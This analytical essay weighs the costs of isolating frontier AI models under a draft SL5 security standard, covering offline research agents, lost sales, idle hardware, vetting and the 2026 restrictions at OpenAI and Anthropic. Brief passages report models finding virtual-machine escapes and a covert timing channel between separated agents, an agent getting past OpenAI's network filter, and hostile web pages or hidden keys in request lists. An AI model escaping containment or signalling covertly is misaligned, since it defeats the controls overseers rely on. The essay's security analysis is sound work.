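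The pilot sites would also serve as emergency shelters for models whose danger a developer discovers only after training. This would work best for a model that had not yet left the laboratory. If the developer had already sent it to a commercial fleet, staff would have to delete every connected copy, and moving the model to a pilot site would not secure a copy that had already been stolen. The same problem affects the SL5 Task Force's aim for laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within a few months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the target as three to six months, and the weights would stay where they were during that time.

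### A research agent that needs the web

A model that answers questions about plutonium or intelligence files is fairly easy to isolate, because most of the material it needs is already on the isolated network. An agent doing AI research is harder to isolate. Suppose it has to reproduce a result from a paper published that morning, and the paper's code needs the newest version of a software library. On a connected machine, the agent could download the code and the library, run the code, search the web for the first error message and try again within minutes.

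A stored collection of packages and web pages, like the one that could make reinforcement learning work offline, would replace much of this. But it would not contain papers published after its last update.

Under the SL5 draft, new material has to come in through a staging area, where people review at least a sample of whatever the automated tools hold back. Developers also have to record which version of the tools checked each item, so that staff can recheck it when the tools improve.

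The delay depends on how often the agent needs something that isn't already stored. Suppose approved material arrives once a day, and the agent needs 12 items, each of which it identifies only after reading the one before. If ten of them are already stored, the agent waits two days for the others, compared with 12 days if none are. Staff can shorten the wait by guessing what the agent will need, for example by bringing in everything the paper cites and every library its code uses.

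The agent's requests can also leak information, because someone outside has to see them. Even a short list of packages and search terms can reveal what the laboratory is working on, and an intruder could hide an encryption key in an odd selection of names. A person should therefore approve each list. Downloading entire collections on a fixed schedule is safer still, because an observer then learns nothing about any particular project.

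A weaker model can help, but what it can do depends on where it runs. Thiergart and colleagues would put one outside the enclave but still on the air-gapped network. There it can write code and run experiments without using up the enclave's cap, but it has no more access to the web than the strong model does. To search the live web, it would have to run on an ordinary connected machine outside the air gap, which goes beyond their design. It could follow links and collect files during the day, and staff could put the results through the staging area in the evening.

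Having a weaker model select pages for the stronger one restores some of the lost speed, but the weaker model might overlook a page whose importance only the stronger one would have recognised. It might also be easier to fool, and if it passed on only a summary, the stronger model could not check the original. Sending the pages along with the summary would reduce that risk. Incoming data does not count towards a limit on outgoing data, so the main drawback of sending more is that people and tools have more to check.

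An isolated agent cannot do work that requires a live connection, such as testing a program against a real online service, renting extra computers from a cloud company or asking a paper's author why the code fails. A hostile web page that gets through the checks can still mislead the agent into spoiling an experiment or adding a flaw to the laboratory's code, although the agent could not send anything out over the internet.

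How much this matters depends on the research. An agent that compares training methods works mostly with the laboratory's own code and data, and might need something new from outside only every few days. An agent that looks for flaws in widely used software needs the latest versions and reports, and a day's delay could make its findings useless.

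## What isolated or restricted inference costs

Waiting a day for a web page is only part of the price of isolation. A developer that isolates or restricts a model may also lose sales, leave expensive chips idle, and have to pay for guarded buildings and vetted staff. The public evidence on these costs is patchy:

| Cost | Best public evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue forgone | Companies' total revenue, usually as an annualised rate | Revenue from each model, and what customers buy when they can't have it |
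| Extra hardware | Prices of large computing contracts; OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring takes | How busy isolated and connected clusters are |
| Slower research | The length of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | How much later the next model arrived as a result |
| Buildings, staff and vetting | Lead times in the SL5 draft; a rough total from Sella Nevo | How much of that total pays for security |

### Sales lost while a model is withheld

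Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, half of it from its newest model. Both numbers are invented. If it withholds that model for three months, it forgoes:

$60 billion × 0.5 × 3/12 = $7.5 billion

This estimate counts every sale of the new model as lost, but many customers would buy an older one instead. If they spent 60% of the money on older models, the loss would fall to $3 billion. A developer that sold the new model only to vetted organisations would also keep some of the revenue.

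A developer that withholds a model loses less profit than revenue, because it needs no chips to serve that model to customers. If serving takes 40% of revenue, $3 billion of lost sales costs the developer $1.8 billion, provided it can put the freed chips to other use. That should be easy at the moment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that both companies need more inference capacity immediately and are looking at existing sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts.

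The loss could also be larger than $7.5 billion. A customer that moves to a rival's newer model may take all its business there and not return after the three months. If customers who account for 5% of the developer's total revenue left for a year, that alone would cost $3 billion.

Real revenue figures are unreliable for such calculations. Reports of AI companies' revenue usually give a *run rate*, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. If a company's monthly sales rose steadily from $2.5 billion to $5 billion over a year, its run rate at the end would be $60 billion, although it had taken in only $45 billion. Some figures come from unnamed sources, and companies can differ on whether to count a cloud partner's share of a sale. The share of revenue from the newest model is even harder to find, and it changes quickly after a release.

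### Chips that sit idle

Demand for a model rises and falls through the day. When customers need fewer chips at night, a developer with a large connected fleet can use the spare ones for a research project or for users in another time zone. It can't easily do this with an isolated cluster, because staff would have to carry the work in and the results out.

Suppose an isolated cluster of 20,000 chips is busy 40% of the time, and a shared fleet would be busy 70% of the time. These are invented rates too. The number of chips that the shared fleet would need for the same work is:

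20,000 × 0.40 ÷ 0.70 = 11,429

About 8,600 of the isolated chips are therefore extra, and each unit of work needs 75% more hardware.

Part of the gap is statistical. Ten teams might each need 800 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 200. If every team has its own cluster and wants a margin of two standard deviations, each needs 1,200 chips, or 12,000 in all. If they share one cluster and their busy periods are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 200 × √10, or about 632, so the same margin requires about 9,265 chips. In practice, colleagues tend to be busy at the same hours, so sharing saves less than this.

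A recent contract gives a rough idea of the price. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a data-centre company, about $45 billion for around 460 megawatts of computing capacity, or about $98 million per megawatt over the life of the contract. Assuming each chip and its share of the cooling draw two kilowatts, the 8,600 extra chips would need about 17 megawatts and cost about $1.7 billion at that rate. They would also take up most of one of the small sites that the two companies are looking for.

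In these examples, the idle hardware costs less than the lost sales, but only because the isolated cluster is small. With ten times as many chips and the same rates of use, the extra hardware would cost about $17 billion. A developer can reduce the waste by giving the cluster work that can wait, such as experiments or generating attempts for reinforcement learning. This is easier on the air-gapped network in the SL5 draft, because training, research and internal inference all run there and can share chips, though not with customers.

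The amount of hardware affected depends on how a developer divides its computing between research, training and serving. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Roughly $5 billion went on research and training, mostly on experiments rather than the final training runs of released models, and about $2 billion went on serving users. On that split, a developer that isolated all its research and training would put about 70% of its computing behind the air gap. The estimate is two years old, and serving may well take a larger share now.

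Government cloud prices give another rough estimate of what separation costs. Amazon's list prices for ordinary servers in GovCloud, its region for US government agencies and their contractors, have generally been about 20–25% higher than in its main Virginia region. GovCloud is connected to the internet, so this difference doesn't include the cost of an air gap. Amazon also runs air-gapped regions for classified work but doesn't publish their prices.

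Monitoring also needs chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, with wide variation between tasks. At that rate, monitoring inference that keeps 10,000 chips busy would take another 2,000. An air-gapped cluster still needs monitoring, since agents can attack other machines on the isolated network. But a cluster that is busy only 40% of the time has room to run the monitors on chips that would otherwise be idle.

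### How much isolation slows research

Delays in getting outside material add up over a project. A project that would take 100 days without isolation might include ten days of work that needs such material. If isolation makes that work take five times as long, the project takes 90 + 50 = 140 days. If the laboratory has already stored most of the material, so that only two days of work depend on outside sources, the project takes 98 + 10 = 108 days. A good offline library can save more time than faster checks on incoming data.

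OpenAI now trains its frontier models on clusters with no live internet access and has built what it calls an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages for agents to browse. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports the company's view that training and "most evaluation" do not need the live internet. OpenAI has not set an end date for the arrangement, which suggests that it finds the running cost acceptable.

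In August, before it had finished the new system, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, it had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of projects involving its forthcoming Astra model were still waiting to move to the new environment, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first.

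The August and October statements are compatible if most of the burden came from the switch to offline training. Engineers have to build an offline web only once, but they must keep it up to date, and other work also continues. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who responded to frequent calls to simply unplug the models by explaining that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. Each change has to work offline without opening a new path to the internet.

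Checking for such paths also takes computing power. OpenAI had teams of its strongest models try to break out, and the models found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines and a way for separated agents to signal each other through the timing of a processor's memory. According to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company has since "reserved substantial compute" for continuous tests of this kind, but it did not say how much.

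This evidence covers training and testing, where the developer chooses the tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage, in which the model gets broader access and the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls around it than on isolation. Putting a whole company's daily work behind an air gap would probably be much more burdensome than isolating training and testing, but we can't tell how much more from OpenAI's offline training.

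### Buildings, guards and vetting

The SL5 draft gives lead times but no budget. Thiergart and colleagues included only requirements that a developer must plan years ahead in their first version, such as buildings, hardware and specialist staff. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within months, but a laboratory could do this only if it had already completed most of the slow and expensive work.

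A chip manufacturer, for example, has to include security features in a chip's design before production begins. A developer must therefore ask for them years before it knows whether it will need them, and it can't avoid the delay by spending more money later.

The buildings would cost more than ordinary data centres or offices. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, with shielding against radio signals. The power supply needs separate conditioning so that nobody can learn anything from its fluctuations. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding to weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store sensitive material.

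The rule that two people with the highest clearance must be present in a secure area increases the number of staff a laboratory needs. Keeping one room open around the clock means covering 168 hours a week with two people on every shift. If each person works 40 hours a week, that takes 8.4 full-time staff, so at least nine people before allowing for holidays and illness. Escorting visitors would take up more of their time.

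All staff would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and people in the two most sensitive groups would also have interviews. Thiergart and colleagues call for repeat checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A laboratory with 1,000 people at the lowest level would repeat about 670 checks a year. People at higher levels would have to accept limits on second jobs and give notice of travel, and those at the top would also have to agree to restrictions that apply after they leave. Some good researchers would surely go elsewhere, a loss that would not appear in a security budget. Even with these measures, the draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

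Limits on where people can work may matter even more. InfoCom cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the safety benefits would justify that burden for a company acting alone. The SL5 draft would reduce the problem by allowing remote offices on the isolated network, but each office would have to meet the same building rules, and anyone who needed that network would be unable to work from home.

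Nevo says full-scale SL5 sites would need "tens of billions in funding". The American government would own the sites, and companies would help run them. But ordinary data centres on this scale also cost tens of billions, as Anthropic's reported contract with Nscale shows, so it is unclear how much of the money would pay for security. The added cost would be only that of the extra protection if a site replaced planned capacity, but nearly the whole sum if it stood mostly unused.

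Nevo proposes hedging the risk by preparing now and deciding later whether laboratories must use the new protections. Over two or three years, government agencies would fund a national effort to develop secure chips, better software checks and small pilot sites. This preparation is worth funding if it costs less than the probability of needing it multiplied by the harm of being unprepared. With invented figures of $3 billion for preparation and a 25% chance of needing SL5, it would be worth funding if being unprepared would do more than $12 billion of harm.

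Nevo gives two reasons for public funding. Much of that harm would fall on people other than the developer, and a company that is the only one paying for strong security falls behind its rivals. If all of them pay, none loses customers to the others, so a common rule would remove part of the cost to each company. Two companies have already taken a small step in that direction without a rule. InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change.

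### The restrictions of 2026

Developers restricted several strong models during 2026, which provides real cases to compare with the hypothetical ones. The restrictions were mainly for safety or to prevent misuse, rather than to prevent weight theft.

From April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model can find and exploit software flaws, and by September it had still not released the model publicly. Outsiders can't tell how much revenue Anthropic lost as a result. It could sell its Fable model to many of the same customers, so the loss was probably well below what Mythos would have earned. The chips that a public release would have needed were also free to serve other models.

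OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra at two stages. Before release, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. In September, OpenAI released the model to selected customers first and gave only a small group access to its full hacking abilities. This second restriction was far milder than Anthropic's, since most paying customers have no use for an advanced hacking tool.

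OpenAI's pause after an agent got past its network filter on 20 September went further, because it stopped tool-using inference inside the company as well as training and testing. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. (Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the original incident to 2 September, but that does not fit OpenAI's count.)

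Work resumed after OpenAI had repaired the flaws its agents had found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. The repairs also had some value outside the company, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used this flaw to run their own code on affected systems. The benefit of finding it should be weighed against the delay caused by the pause.

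If the 11-day pause delayed the release of a model that would earn $30 billion a year by the same length of time, the developer would forgo roughly $0.9 billion, before subtracting any revenue that older models earned instead. Idle chips would cost much less. A 100-megawatt cluster left unused for 11 days would waste about $59 million, at the price in the Nscale deal and assuming a five-year contract. The cost of a short pause therefore depends mainly on whether it delays the next release. That delay could be shorter than the pause if staff do other useful work in the meantime, or longer if a large training run is hard to restart.

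In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The requirements include both isolation and more evidence of good behaviour throughout training, so not all of the slowdown can be attributed to isolation.

None of these cases had a comparison group. If OpenAI's revenue rose during the autumn, it might have risen faster with GPT-6.1 Astra on sale, or customers might hardly have noticed the model's absence. The companies also chose when and how to restrict their models, and each had another strong model to sell. A developer that had to withhold its only competitive model would probably lose a much larger share of its revenue.

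The cases are also weak evidence of what developers give up to protect weights. An online service for a few approved customers still keeps the weights on connected servers, and refusing dangerous requests doesn't remove any copies. The September pause stopped most internal inference, but only for 11 days. To secure the weights as the SL5 draft proposes, OpenAI would have to keep the model off ordinary machines for as long as it was worth stealing.

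### Whether withholding will become cheaper

Thiergart and colleagues argue that internal research will become more valuable than sales as laboratories approach fully automated AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model might autonomously build its successor in as little as one or two years. If they are right, a developer could keep its best model to itself and still get most of the value.

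One objection is that isolation slows the very research that is supposed to hold the value. Let C be what a model would earn from customers each month, V the value of the research it could do inside the company, and s the share of that research lost to isolation. A developer that withholds the model from customers and uses it only on an isolated network gives up C + sV a month. With invented numbers, in billions of dollars:

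| Invented case | C | V | s | Cost of withholding and isolating | Share of the model's total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales dominate | 2.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 2.55 | 85% |
| Research dominates | 2.5 | 25 | 10% | 5.0 | 18% |
| Research dominates, good offline library | 2.5 | 25 | 2% | 3.0 | 11% |
| Research dominates, severe slowdown | 2.5 | 25 | 30% | 10.0 | 36% |

If research becomes ten times as valuable as sales, the developer gives up a much smaller share of the model's value, which supports the SL5 argument. But the cost in dollars rises as research becomes more valuable, because each lost day is worth more. A company in a close race would care a great deal about a 30% slowdown, even if it no longer worried about lost sales.

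The argument therefore depends largely on s. OpenAI's offline training suggests that s can be small when the work uses stored material and simulated tools. Nobody has shown that the loss would be small when agents do most of a company's research and need to exchange software, data and results with the outside world every day.

A second objection is that withholding the newest model could leave a developer short of cash. Customers pay now, but research brings in money later and only if it succeeds, while chips have to be paid for every month. Suppose the developer with $60 billion of revenue a year, or $5 billion a month, spends $4 billion a month on computing. If it withholds the newest model and customers buy nothing in its place, it takes in only $2.5 billion a month. It then has to find another $1.5 billion a month, or $18 billion a year, for computing alone.

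Investors might cover the shortfall if they believed the research was worth more than the lost sales. They would have to take much of this on trust, since the laboratory couldn't test a secret model's value in the market and could show them only some of its results. Revenue from older or distilled models would help, but it would shrink as competitors released better ones. Nevo's plan would have the government pay for the secure buildings, but it would not replace the lost sales.

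The SL5 forecast may still prove right for a laboratory whose models do most of its research. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for more places to serve customers, and those customers help pay for the computing their research depends on.
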